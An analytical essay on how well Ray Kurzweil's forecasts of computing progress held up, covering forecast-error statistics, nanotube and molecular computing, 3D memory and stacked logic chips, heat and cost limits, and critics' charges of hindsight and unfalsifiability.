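Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how forecasts get worse with distance. They treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate instead of cancelling out. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead grows in proportion to

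τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. They started with 66 technologies, dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, and made 6,391 test forecasts for the rest. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but they were larger than they would be if yearly shocks were independent, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next.

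Applying their full formula to their figures for the price of a transistor gives the following ranges.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in price | 95 per cent margin, either way | Margin in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | Factor of 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 150-fold | Factor of 10 | 4½ |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | Factor of 35 | 7 |

So even if a trend this regular continues, a forecaster can at best predict when a price level twenty years away will be reached to within about seven years. By the same calculation, the hundredfold shortfall in Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2023 is outside the range expected after 18 years if price-performance changes as steadily as the price of transistors, but within it if price-performance is as erratic as the price of memory chips.

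Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to predict too much or too little progress. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of their series were long enough to test this. A trend that has held for some time is therefore a good guide to the next decade.

Neither study shows what happens when a technology reaches its limit. Nagy and colleagues included a series only if the product kept the same function throughout, and their series last between 10 and 39 years. Most of Farmer and Lafond's series are for chemicals. Much of that data comes from a 1972 book and stops around then, so a technology that levelled off later would still count as a steady improver.

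### Transport, electricity and the scope of the law

Transport is the usual counterexample to a general law of accelerating progress. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), observed that technological change outside computing and communications had "slowed to a crawl". Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier and often travelled more slowly. He reports that believers in Kurzweil's future reply that this will not matter, because people will one day send their minds through networks and assemble goods on the spot. In replying this way, they concede that progress in transport has slowed.

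Electricity is another case where succession has been irregular. Farmer and Lafond report that coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, after inflation. Nuclear power, the expected successor, became commercial in 1956, and its cost then roughly doubled or tripled. For decades, experts' forecasts of that cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Solar cells had their first practical use in 1958, and by 2013 their price had fallen about 2,330-fold. A cheap successor did come, but it took more than half a century and was not the one experts had expected.

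A more careful reply limits Kurzweil's claim to information technologies. He now states the law of accelerating returns that way, but he did not at first. In his 2001 essay he wrote that the law "applies to all of technology" and that information technologies are where it "can be measured with remarkable precision". The second statement concerns measurement and does not narrow the law's scope. Airliners had by then flown at the same speed for some forty years, so the exception was already known. A defender could say that Kurzweil meant technology as a whole, not every measure of it. But then the law would not imply that computing performance will keep rising either.

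One of the essay's broader examples is Moore's law expressed in terms of length. Kurzweil writes that technology, mechanical as well as electronic, was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension per decade. Doubling the number of transistors in a given area every two years shrinks their length and width by a factor of 1.41 each time, or 5.6 over ten years.

"Information technology" is also hard to define. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes one popular book that counts almost every part of medicine as an information technology, and another, *The Second Machine Age*, that exempts batteries because they are chemical devices. Kelly objects to this kind of excuse because making chips is also an intensely chemical process. But he is wrong that solar cells have not improved exponentially. Farmer and Lafond estimate that solar cell prices have fallen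 by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, which is exponential but slow.

Kelly offers a better reason for treating information separately. The fields with the fastest gains all benefit from making things smaller, and a bit of information can be stored or moved using ever less matter and energy. Passengers cannot be shrunk, and doubling a vehicle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy. Farmer and Lafond's figures fit this explanation. The costs of transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing halved at least every two years, while none of the other 48 improving technologies halved in cost in less than about six years.

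A field can also join the fast group. Quiggin estimates that progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, once the signals were digital. Larry Roberts, an architect of the early internet, dates the change to about 1993 and partly credits American deregulation. Optical fibre was already in place by then, but it could not deliver its full benefit until the law changed. Prices that had halved every 79 months began to halve every 12 months.

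### How often a successor comes on time

None of these studies lists technologies that reached their limits along with the date when each one's successor matched the old trend, so they can't be used to calculate a base rate. Their data do suggest that a successor usually comes eventually if the technology's purpose remains valuable. In the long records for storing and transmitting information, successors have often come soon enough to sustain an exponential trend, but these are only two cases besides computing, and storage has since faltered. Transport speed, accelerators and electricity all went decades without such a successor. This record alone gives no grounds for near-certainty that computing will stay on its trend.

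The established technology improves faster in computing than in most fields, which makes it harder to replace. Suppose silicon doubles its price-performance every two years, and a rival starts out eight times worse but doubles every year and a half. The rival needs 18 years to catch up. If silicon instead doubles only every six years, the rival catches up in six, so a slowdown does help the successor, as Kurzweil says. But price-performance is then only a quarter of what the old trend would have delivered, and it doesn't return to that trend until year 18, when the rival would have caught up even without the slowdown.

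Computing has the advantages of an enormous market and of handling information, which in principle needs very little matter or energy. But if information technologies improved so fast because their parts kept shrinking, their past record is a weaker guide to future progress once the parts can hardly shrink further. A successor that improves by stacking parts of the same size needs more material and power for every layer it adds.

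## The forecast of three-dimensional molecular computing and what was built

Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to combine stacking with much smaller parts, down to the size of single molecules. Chip makers have since used stacking on a large scale, almost entirely in silicon.

### The forecasts in order

Kurzweil described the successor to flat chips many times between 1999 and 2013, and both the technology and the dates changed.

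| Year | Successor | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes | Common by 2019 |
| 2000 | One of at least twenty candidates, nanotubes being his favourite | None |
| 2001 | The third dimension, with DNA and quantum computing among the technologies that could carry the trend | Moore's law ends by 2019 |
| About 2003 | Three-dimensional molecular computing | In 10 or 15 years |
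| 2005 | Three-dimensional molecular computing, most probably with nanotubes | Flat scaling ends before 2020 |
| 2006 | The same | Flat scaling ends by 2022 |
| 2007 | The same | A nanotube circuit on sale in 2008 |
| 2013 | Three-dimensional computing | None |

The first entry comes from the forecasts for 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Slashdot reported on a test in which 34 volunteers judged 105 statements from these forecasts. They rated 52 per cent false and another 15 per cent weakly false. The nanotube forecast was clearly wrong, since no computer on sale in 2019 used nanotubes for its circuits.

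Kurzweil told the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that nobody could necessarily anticipate which candidate technology would prevail, but that chips would clearly go into the third dimension. This is compatible with his calling the sixth paradigm "obvious" a year later, because he was again referring to the third dimension.

His statements about the other candidates are harder to reconcile. In 2003 he dismissed quantum, biological and DNA computing as "the wrong list", though two of the three had been on his own list in 2001. He had good reason to drop them, because a quantum computer is faster only for certain kinds of problem, and a test tube of DNA takes hours to produce an answer. But in 2005 he again listed DNA and quantum computing among the technologies that would lead to the sixth paradigm.

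Kurzweil said in a talk on the website Edge, about four years after the 1999 book, that there was now "universal belief" that three-dimensional molecular computing was feasible and would arrive well before Moore's law ran out. Laboratories had by then made single nanotube transistors and a few small circuits. Kurzweil (2006) moved his date for the end of shrinking to 2022, which he credited to Intel. Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that Intel's engineers were "quite confident" of molecular computing and that a nanotube circuit would reach the market in 2008. By 2013 he had dropped the word "molecular" and wrote only of computing in three dimensions.

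### How a nanotube transistor works

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a seamless cylinder a nanometre or two across. IEEE Spectrum's *How We'll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand* explains that a nanotube transistor looks much like a silicon one, but with nanotubes instead of silicon in the channel.

A nanotube channel one nanometre thick leaves almost no material out of the gate's reach, so the gate can still switch the current off when the channel is very short. Electrons also move through a nanotube with little resistance. Atomic vibrations in a block of silicon knock electrons off course in every direction, but an electron in a nanotube can only move forwards or backwards, and most vibrations are too weak to reverse it. In *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era*, Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues (2025) report that electrons in a clean tube travel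 more than a micrometre before anything turns them back, about a hundred times the length of a modern channel.

They also derive a minimum time for charging the channel, which is twice its length divided by the speed of the electrons. For a 10-nanometre channel this is about 0.025 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), while one cycle of a 5-gigahertz clock lasts 200 picoseconds. Kurzweil relied on a similar calculation in 2005 when he reported that nanotube circuits might run a thousand times faster than the computers of the time. But silicon transistors can also switch in far less than a clock cycle. Clock speeds are limited by heat and by delays in long wires, and faster switching doesn't remove these limits.

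To work as a switch, the channel must be a semiconductor, and that depends on how the sheet is rolled. Physicists describe each way of rolling it by two whole numbers, n and m. If n − m is divisible by three, the tube conducts like a metal and no gate can turn it off. Otherwise it is a semiconductor with a band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, of

E = 2γa/d

where d is the tube's diameter, a is the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms (0.142 nanometres) and γ is a constant of about 2.7 electronvolts. A tube one nanometre wide has a gap of about 0.77 electronvolts. Above 1.4 nanometres the gap is so small that the transistor leaks, and below 0.8 it becomes difficult to get current in from a metal contact. Bharadwaj and colleagues put the useful range at 0.9 to 1.3 nanometres.

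### Sorting, alignment and contacts

About a third of carbon nanotubes are metallic when nothing controls how they form. The (12,0) tube is metallic and the (13,0) tube is a good semiconductor, although their diameters differ by less than a tenth of a nanometre. Manufacturers therefore have to sort the tubes after growing them, usually in a liquid containing molecules that stick to one type more than the other.

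Sorting has to remove almost every metallic tube. Suppose a chip has a billion transistors with ten tubes in each. If 99.99 per cent of the tubes are semiconducting, the chip contains a million metallic ones, each of which leaks current constantly. Reducing that number to 100 requires a purity of 99.999999 per cent. In 2005 Kurzweil described two possible solutions, an automatic sorting method from Berkeley and Stanford and an IBM technique for destroying metallic tubes on the wafer. Both worked on small numbers of tubes, but neither came close to this purity.

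The tubes also have to lie side by side. One tube carries at most about 15 to 20 microamperes in practice, so matching a silicon transistor takes 50 to 200 parallel tubes per micrometre of width. At 200 per micrometre, their centres are 5 nanometres apart. Tubes deposited from a liquid tend to point in all directions and clump together. In 2020 a team at Peking University covered a 10-centimetre wafer with aligned tubes at 100 to 200 per micrometre and a purity above 99.9999 per cent. The density met the target, but that purity would still leave thousands of metallic tubes in the billion-transistor chip.

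The contacts are the third difficulty. Current must pass from a metal electrode into a tube through a tiny area, and resistance rises as engineers shorten the contact to fit more transistors on the chip. A computer also needs two kinds of transistor, one that carries current with electrons and one that uses the gaps electrons leave behind. Palladium makes good contacts for the second kind, but many metals suited to the first react with air.

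Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that purity, reliable contacts and drift in the switching voltage under prolonged load are still obstacles to commercial use. Their comparison of materials also shows that the advantage of a thin channel is mostly theoretical so far. The best nanotube transistors need 73 to 94 millivolts on the gate to change the leakage current tenfold, while silicon fin transistors need only 65 to 70 and so switch off more sharply.

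### From Nantero to the foundries

Kurzweil's most commercial example in 2005 was Nantero, a Massachusetts company that had made a wafer with ten billion nanotube junctions in 2003. Nantero was developing memory. Its later cells stored a bit in a tangled film of nanotubes, where one voltage pulse pushed the tubes into contact and another separated them, changing the film's resistance. The tubes did not need to be aligned and some could be metallic, which avoided the hardest part of building nanotube circuits. Kurzweil thought Nantero's memory might replace RAM, flash and disks, and it was probably the circuit he expected in 2008. Fujitsu licensed the technology in 2016 and planned to sell chips by the end of 2018, but they did not appear by then either.

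Progress with logic was slower. Stanford researchers made the first three-dimensional nanotube circuits when a nanotube computer was "at least 10 years off", according to Foresight Institute's *Technology Review*. In 2013 a Stanford team built a very simple nanotube computer with 178 transistors. In 2019 Max Shulaker's group at MIT presented RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, which ran a short program that printed a greeting. Its features were about a micrometre across, similar to those of silicon chips in the 1980s.

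The MIT group found that some combinations of logic gates are much less sensitive to metallic tubes than others. By using only the tolerant combinations, they could build the processor with tubes of only 99.99 per cent purity. The metallic tubes still leak current, however, which would waste a great deal of power in a chip with billions of transistors.

In 2020 the same group moved its process into two commercial factories, run by Analog Devices and SkyWater, and cut the time to deposit nanotubes on a wafer from two days to about two and a half minutes. In 2024 a group at Peking University built a small processor for neural networks from 3,000 nanotube transistors, fewer than MIT had used five years earlier. In December 2025 researchers from Stanford, MIT and other universities presented a chip, made by SkyWater, with layers of nanotube transistors and a new type of memory above ordinary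 silicon circuits. In early tests it performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip, mainly because data travelled a shorter distance between memory and logic.

That chip, with its factory-made molecular devices stacked in three dimensions, is the closest anyone has come to what Kurzweil forecast. But SkyWater's process is of a generation that leading chip makers reached in the early 2000s, and silicon still performs many of the chip's functions.

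Large manufacturers are now putting more effort into a different material. In June 2026 the research centre imec, the equipment maker ASML and the chip maker TSMC built transistors with channels a few atoms thick. According to *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026), they used standard production equipment on a full-sized 300-millimetre wafer. The gates were 28 nanometres long and the transistors were 50 nanometres apart, which is close to the spacing in current silicon chips. 94 per cent of the devices worked. This is a strong result for a laboratory, but at that rate only about two in every thousand circuits of 100 transistors would work.

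Flat sheets avoid two of the nanotube's problems because they have no metallic variety to remove and do not need to be lined up. They share the problem of contacts, and electrons move through them more slowly than through silicon or a nanotube. Kurzweil did not name them among his candidates, although he could reasonably count them as molecular computing.

### Switches made of single molecules

Avi Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner proposed in 1974 that a single molecule could act as an electronic component. Kurzweil's favourite example in 2005 was the rotaxane, a rod-shaped molecule with a ring around it. A voltage moves the ring between two positions on the rod, which changes how well the molecule conducts, so the positions can represent 0 and 1.

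In 2007 researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles built a memory with 160,000 bits, each stored in a small group of molecules where two wires crossed. Many of the cells did not work, and the rest wore out after being switched a small number of times, while a commercial memory has to survive at least thousands of rewrites. Chemists can make trillions of identical molecules, but the contact with the metal wire varies from molecule to molecule, and so does the current.

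Conventional memory has since overtaken the densities that made these devices attractive. Kurzweil wrote that rotaxanes could store 100 gigabits per square inch, when a flash memory card held 6.5. In 2025 Samsung described a flash chip that stores 28 gigabits per square millimetre, or about 18,000 per square inch. Samsung achieved this density, about 180 times what Kurzweil hoped for from rotaxanes, by stacking silicon memory cells.

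### What went vertical

"Three-dimensional" covers several different techniques. Some change the shape of a transistor, while others put one device or chip on top of another.

| Technique | Layers of devices | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin transistors | One | In mass production since 2012 |
| Gate-all-around transistors | One | In mass production at Samsung since 2022 and TSMC since 2025 |
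| 3D NAND flash | 321 at SK Hynix | In mass production since 2013 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Usually 8 or 12 memory chips | In mass production since the mid-2010s |
| Bonded chip stacks | Usually two chips | On sale in processors for personal computers since 2022 |
| Complementary stacked transistors | Two | Laboratory only |

Logic chips first moved towards three dimensions with fin transistors. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the channel and controls it from one side. Intel turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate over three of its sides, which reduced leakage. Lifeboat Foundation describes these chips as a small step from two dimensions towards three. The fins let engineers keep shrinking transistors, but the transistors still sit in a single layer.

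Gate-all-around transistors go further in the same direction. The channel is a stack of several thin silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. All the sheets belong to the same transistor, so the chip still has a single layer of transistors.

These two designs have kept flat scaling going, but at a much slower pace. TSMC says that its 2-nanometre generation, in production since late 2025, fits at least 15 per cent more onto a chip than the version it introduced about two years earlier, whereas Moore's law would require 100 per cent more. The industry roadmap that Kurzweil (2007) cited projected features of 4 nanometres by 2020, but gates are still more than twice that length. Flat scaling therefore slowed before transistors reached the size of a few atoms, the point at which Kurzweil had expected it to end.

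The change was much larger in flash memory. Before 2013, manufacturers laid the cells flat and shrank them until each held so few electrons that neighbouring cells disturbed one another. In 3D NAND, they deposit dozens or hundreds of alternating films, etch deep, narrow holes through them and line the holes with charge-storing materials. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting film. The cells can be larger than the last flat ones because manufacturers now increase density by adding films.

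Samsung started with 24 layers in August 2013, and SK Hynix began mass production with 321 in November 2024, so the number of layers doubled about every three years. Samsung's dense chip of 2025 had more than 400. Etching holes this deep has become difficult, and SK Hynix makes them in three sections, which it then has to line up.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made by stacking finished memory chips. Manufacturers grind each chip thin, drill holes through it, fill them with copper and join the chips together, so that data can travel through thousands of short vertical connections. The first graphics card with HBM, from AMD in 2015, used stacks of four chips, and the HBM4 standard of 2025 allows 16. Stacking is mainly meant to move data faster, and a bit costs considerably more in HBM than in ordinary memory chips.

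Bonded stacks apply a similar idea to processors. In 2022 AMD bonded a memory chip directly to the top of a processor, with copper contacts about 9 micrometres apart. That spacing is small for chip packaging, but it is more than a hundred times the spacing of the transistors underneath. So engineers can connect whole blocks of circuitry this way, but not individual transistors.

Complementary stacked transistors would remove that restriction. In today's CMOS circuits, the two transistors of each pair sit side by side. Stacking one above the other cuts the pair's area by about half. Intel, Samsung and TSMC showed working examples at an IEEE conference in December 2023.

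The most advanced version so far is the "nanostack" that IBM (2026) announced in June, with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. Schilling (2026) classes it as a complementary stacked design in *NanoStack*. IBM Research's *What is a nanostack* explains that the transistors are staggered like bricks and that separating the two kinds of transistor lets engineers choose a different material for each. IBM calls the technology "0.7 nm", but The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) points out that this name, like "2 nm", is not a measurement.

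Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that the nanostack has nearly twice the density of the chip IBM showed in 2021. Under Moore's law, density would grow by a factor of 5.7 in five years. Adding a second layer would roughly double the density even if nothing in the layers shrank, so most of the gain probably comes from stacking. Lee reports that IBM expects such chips on the market in as little as five years. The company told Chen (2026) that the design offers at least another decade of scaling, as reported in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*.

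The industry's 2022 roadmap was similar. It kept the spacing of the finest wires at 16 nanometres from 2028 onwards and increased density further by adding layers, with two in 2031, four in 2034 and six in 2037. On that schedule, flat scaling ends about ten years later than Kurzweil said in 2001. The number of layers then triples in six years, doubling about every four years.

### Why logic is harder to stack than memory

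One obstacle is heat, which a chip produces wherever its transistors switch but can shed only through its surface. If engineers stack ten equally active layers on the same area, ten times as much heat has to pass through each square centimetre, and the heat from the lowest layer has to cross all the others. The problem grows with the size of a solid block, because doubling the length of each side multiplies the volume, and so the power, by eight but the surface only by four.

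Memory mostly avoids this because only a small fraction of the cells in a flash chip are active at any moment, so a chip with 321 layers does not use 321 times the power of a single-layer chip. In a processor, a much larger share of the transistors switch, and they do so billions of times a second.

AMD had trouble with heat in stacks of only two layers. In its first stacked processors, the added silicon lay between the cores and the cooler, so AMD ran these processors more slowly than the ordinary versions. In 2024 it moved the memory underneath so that the cores could touch the cooler. Partly as a result, the base clock of the corresponding model rose from 4.2 to 4.7 gigahertz.

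Kurzweil argued for the third dimension mainly by analogy with the brain. He often said that we live in a three-dimensional world and "might as well use the third dimension". But the brain can fill a volume with circuitry because its circuits are slow. It uses about 20 watts in some 1,300 cubic centimetres, and blood vessels cool it throughout. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor, gives off up to 700 watts with its memory, and its main chip has a volume of about 0.6 cubic centimetres. That is roughly 70,000 times as much power per unit of volume.

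Kurzweil's highest estimate for nanotube circuitry conflicts with basic physics unless computers change radically. In 2001 he wrote that a cubic inch of it would be a million times as powerful as the human brain. His figure was up to 100 million times in 2005 and 100 billion times in the 2007 talk. With his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain, the 2007 figure comes to 10²⁷ per second. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If each calculation erased a single bit, the cube would give off about 3 megawatts, or about twelve times as much heat per square centimetre as the surface of the Sun.

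In principle, a computer can avoid Landauer's minimum by never erasing information, and Kurzweil has discussed such "reversible" designs. But nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips, which use far more energy per operation than the minimum. The minimum is not a problem for the 2001 claim, since its cube would need only about 60 watts at that level.

The other obstacle is cost. In 3D NAND, one etching step creates cells in every film at once, so an extra layer is cheap. Suppose the shared steps cost 100 units and each film adds 1. The average cost per layer is then 5.2 units with 24 layers and 1.3 with 321. These savings shrink as layers are added, so stacking follows its own S-curve. Doubling the number of layers to 642 lowers the average only to 1.16, and it can never fall below 1, the cost of a film.

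Logic does not benefit from this shortcut. Its circuits form an irregular pattern that differs from layer to layer, so manufacturers have to print and etch each one separately. Suppose that a flat chip costs 100 units, of which 80 are for the layer of transistors and its wiring, and that nine out of ten layers come out without a fatal fault. The cost per working layer is then

(20 + 80n) / (n × 0.9ⁿ)

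for n layers, because a fault in any one of them ruins the stack. One layer costs 111 units, two layers also cost 111 each, and four cost 130 each. In this example a second layer saves nothing and further layers make computing dearer. Memory makers suffer less from faults, since they can test chips before stacking them and switch in spare cells for bad ones.

IBM's design reduces the cost by using some of the steps to make both transistors of a pair. This works for two layers but is harder to extend to more. Adding a complete layer of silicon transistors on top of a finished circuit is also difficult, because making high-quality silicon devices normally requires temperatures that would damage the wiring below.

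Nanotubes and atom-thick sheets have an advantage as added layers because, as Bharadwaj and colleagues point out, manufacturers can add both below 400 degrees Celsius, which the finished circuit can survive. SkyWater's chip with nanotubes above silicon depends on this. If molecular materials enter commercial logic, they may well do so as upper layers on silicon chips, where they would not need to outperform the transistors underneath.

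### Whether the third dimension arrived on time

Kurzweil has a good case that chips moved into the third dimension about when he expected. In about 2003 he predicted the move in 10 or 15 years, between 2013 and 2018. Samsung began selling 3D NAND in 2013, and high-bandwidth memory reached customers in 2015. He also identified the right kind of device. In 2005 he described chips with stacked memory cells, which Matrix Semiconductor was already selling, and a cylindrical memory cell designed by Fujio Masuoka, the inventor of flash. The cells in 3D NAND are also cylinders, with the gate wrapped around a vertical channel.

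These chips are still silicon, but that alone is a weak reason to place them in the fifth paradigm, since Kurzweil's fourth and fifth paradigms both use transistors. If moving from separate transistors to flat chips counts as a new paradigm, moving from flat chips to stacks can too.

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast was more specific, though. He presented stacked silicon as an intermediate step towards molecular computing and thought nanotubes were the most likely way to get there. More than twenty years later, stacked silicon is in mass production, but molecular logic is still in the laboratory. Flat scaling has slowed sharply, roughly when he expected, but no molecular technology is ready to take over. The forecast was wrong as he worded it in 2005, and only his looser wording from 2001 and 2013 fits what manufacturers built.

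Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that two and three dimensions form a continuum. He noted that the human cortex is a sheet with only six layers, which evolution folded to fit more into the skull. The idea of a continuum describes current hardware reasonably well, since flat processors sit beside or beneath stacks of memory. It also means that there is no definite date at which computing becomes three-dimensional. By his own account, chips in 2001 already contained up to 20 layers of material, which one could count as a start.

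Flash memory went from one layer of cells to more than 300 in eleven years. This kept its density rising after flat cells had stopped shrinking, as Kurzweil expected a successor paradigm to do. His forecasts of machine intelligence, however, depend mainly on logic, and commercial logic chips still have one layer of transistors, apart from a few products that bond two chips together. To double the density of logic every two years for twenty years by stacking alone, manufacturers would need about a thousand layers. The 2022 roadmap projected six by 2037.

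## Is the sequence chosen after the fact, and could the claim fail?

Under Kurzweil's looser wording, stacked silicon counts as the sixth paradigm, even though he expected molecular devices. Critics have found similar freedom elsewhere in his argument. A writer who already knows that computing became cheaper can choose which machines to plot, where one paradigm ends and the next begins, how to measure progress and what to accept as a successor. With enough freedom in these choices, the argument would fit almost any history of improving computers.

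### What the critics said

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) described a talk in which Kurzweil extended Moore's law back to the first calculating machines by treating chips as one of five phases. Lanier wondered whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points" that fitted the curves he wanted. To show how easy this is, he listed Sputnik, the Moon landings, the space shuttle and some failed Mars missions, which suggest that space exploration is winding down. He also arranged American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage and the movements of the 1960s into a curve of moral progress that should have shot upwards around 1969.

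Both lists consist of events with no common unit, whereas price-performance is measured. Researchers who chose other machines also found rapid growth after 1945, so Kurzweil's choice of machines, including the entries Tuomi disputed, cannot explain the trend. Lanier's objection is much stronger against the five phases. Kurzweil defines a paradigm as "a method or approach to solving a problem", which fits CMOS circuits and multicore processors as well as vacuum tubes. Historians can therefore reasonably count two transitions or six instead of four.

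Kurzweil's supporters use the same freedom. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends his accelerating curve against recent estimates that price-performance doubles only every two or three years. It attributes the slower figures to a "GPU paradigm" that is levelling off. GPUs (graphics processors) are integrated circuits, so they belong to Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. If a defender can create a new paradigm whenever growth slows, no slowdown can count against the curve.

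Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, in The Technium, criticizes Kurzweil's idea of the singularity, a coming period of change so rapid that it transforms human life. Kelly calls the singularity a "phantom" that appears whenever people look back along an exponential curve, because on an ordinary scale such a curve looks flat in the past and steep at its latest point, whatever the date. His main target is a chart of major events in evolution and technology. The objection does not affect the price forecasts, because the year in which $1,000 buys a given number of calculations per second does not depend on how anyone draws a graph.

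The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objects to extrapolation rather than to hindsight. He writes that believers in the singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely and accept its rescue by nanotechnology "as a given", while the chip industry worries about whether the rescue will come. The first point is wrong about Kurzweil, who expects Moore's law to end. The second is partly fair because, although Kurzweil gave reasons to think that nanotubes would work, neither his equations nor his history shows that a successor has to be ready on time.

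In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Theodore Modis calls Kurzweil's method "some sort of pseudo-science" and complains of imprecise definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. A more careful author could correct these faults in Kurzweil's work, so they do not show that the claim is untestable.

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, came closest to that charge. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, embedded in clothing and surroundings. Smartphones and tablets were already on sale in 2005, Rennie points out, so if they count as fulfilling the prediction, it had come true before Kurzweil made it.

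Another of Rennie's examples concerns the sixth paradigm, three-dimensional chips, which Kurzweil predicted in 1999 would be common by 2009. He later said that "many if not most" of the chips then being made used vertical stacking. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that expected stacked devices to reach only about 25 per cent of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. Kurzweil counted his prediction as a success, though he had expected a real development too early.

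Most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were specific enough to fail, so the problem lies more in how they were scored. He counted 89 of the 108 as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct. Volunteers from LessWrong divided the same book's forecasts for that year into 172 statements. According to Letters from Prometheus, they judged 42 per cent true, 46 per cent false and 12 per cent too vague to assess.

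Kurzweil is least open to criticism over his choice of measure, since he adopted price-performance before clock speeds stalled.

### Falsifiability and accommodation

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. No number of white swans can refute the claim that a black swan exists somewhere, because there is always another place to look. "Some technology will eventually replace flat chips" has the same problem, since a year without a replacement leaves all later years open. Adding "by 2020" makes it refutable. A claim that cannot be refuted may still be true, but it gives an engineer or investor no date to plan around.

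Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so a forecaster has to know what those conditions are and whether they will continue. The conditions behind the falling price of computing include physical room for improvement and a market large enough to pay for it.

The charge of hindsight concerns accommodation, which means fitting a theory to known facts rather than predicting unknown ones. Dmitri Mendeleev accommodated the known chemical elements when he arranged them in his periodic table. He also left gaps and described the elements that should fill them, and chemists found three of these, gallium, scandium and germanium, within about fifteen years. The discoveries impressed his contemporaries because he could not have adjusted the table to fit them.

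Probability theory shows why this matters. New evidence multiplies the odds that a theory is true by

P(evidence if the theory is true) / P(evidence if the theory is false)

Suppose a reader gives the law of accelerating returns even odds of being true. If it is true, a chart that Kurzweil draws afterwards is certain to show several technologies along a rising line. If it is false and computing merely improved quickly for a century, he still has, say, a 90 per cent chance of being able to produce such a chart. The chart then raises the odds only from 1:1 to about 1.1:1.

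Now suppose Kurzweil publishes a figure for price-performance twenty years ahead. The outcome has an 80 per cent chance of falling within a factor of three of his figure if the law is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. If the odds that the law is true start even, a hit raises them to 4 to 1 and a miss lowers them to 1 to 4. The forecast is more informative because he cannot adjust it to fit the result.

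Philosophers disagree about whether it matters in itself if a theory comes before or after the evidence for it, but the order need not matter here. If Kurzweil had fixed his rules for choosing machines and separating paradigms, then applied them to historical records he had not seen, those records would have tested his theory as well as new data would.

### The trend and the paradigm

Kurzweil gave his fullest reply to such criticism in October 2011, after Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged him in *Technology Review*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law but an assertion about how well past rates of progress predict future ones. They said that this law and others like it "will work until they don't". That remark concerns extrapolation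 rather than the choice of paradigms.

Most of Allen and Greaves's case was about software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to copy brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and he thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts found too little support in the article to settle the matter. Without a detailed understanding of the brain, engineers have since built systems that write essays and pass bar exams. This counts against Allen and Greaves's expectations for software, but it has no bearing on whether hardware will keep getting cheaper.

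In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. The omission makes little difference for hardware prices, because the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, repeats the essay's formula.

Kurzweil's main answer was that Allen had confused a paradigm with the longer trend. Shrinking vacuum tubes eventually stopped working, he wrote, but as its end became clear, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that computing must stop getting cheaper when Moore's law ends. But Allen and Greaves were talking about the law of accelerating returns, which describes the longer trend. Replying that only paradigms end assumes the point in dispute. The history of the tube doesn't help his case much either, since computer builders were already turning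 to transistors while tubes were still improving.

He had taken a more careful position five years earlier. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told Kelly that a straight line on a logarithmic chart may be extended only if the paradigms needed to support it "are available and will not saturate", and that this was why he had discussed future technologies at such length. By this standard, the forecast needs engineering evidence about particular successors as well as the historical trend. That makes it easier to test, and means that the failure of nanotube logic to arrive on time counts against it, even though the price of computing has continued to fall.

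### Molecules in a gas

Kurzweil also defended the idea that technology can follow a law at all. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, he told Allen, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very accurately. Likewise, he argued, individual research projects succeed or fail unpredictably, while the overall price-performance of computing follows a smooth course. He had already remarked in his 2001 essay on how smooth the trends were, considering the "intense human drama" behind every point.

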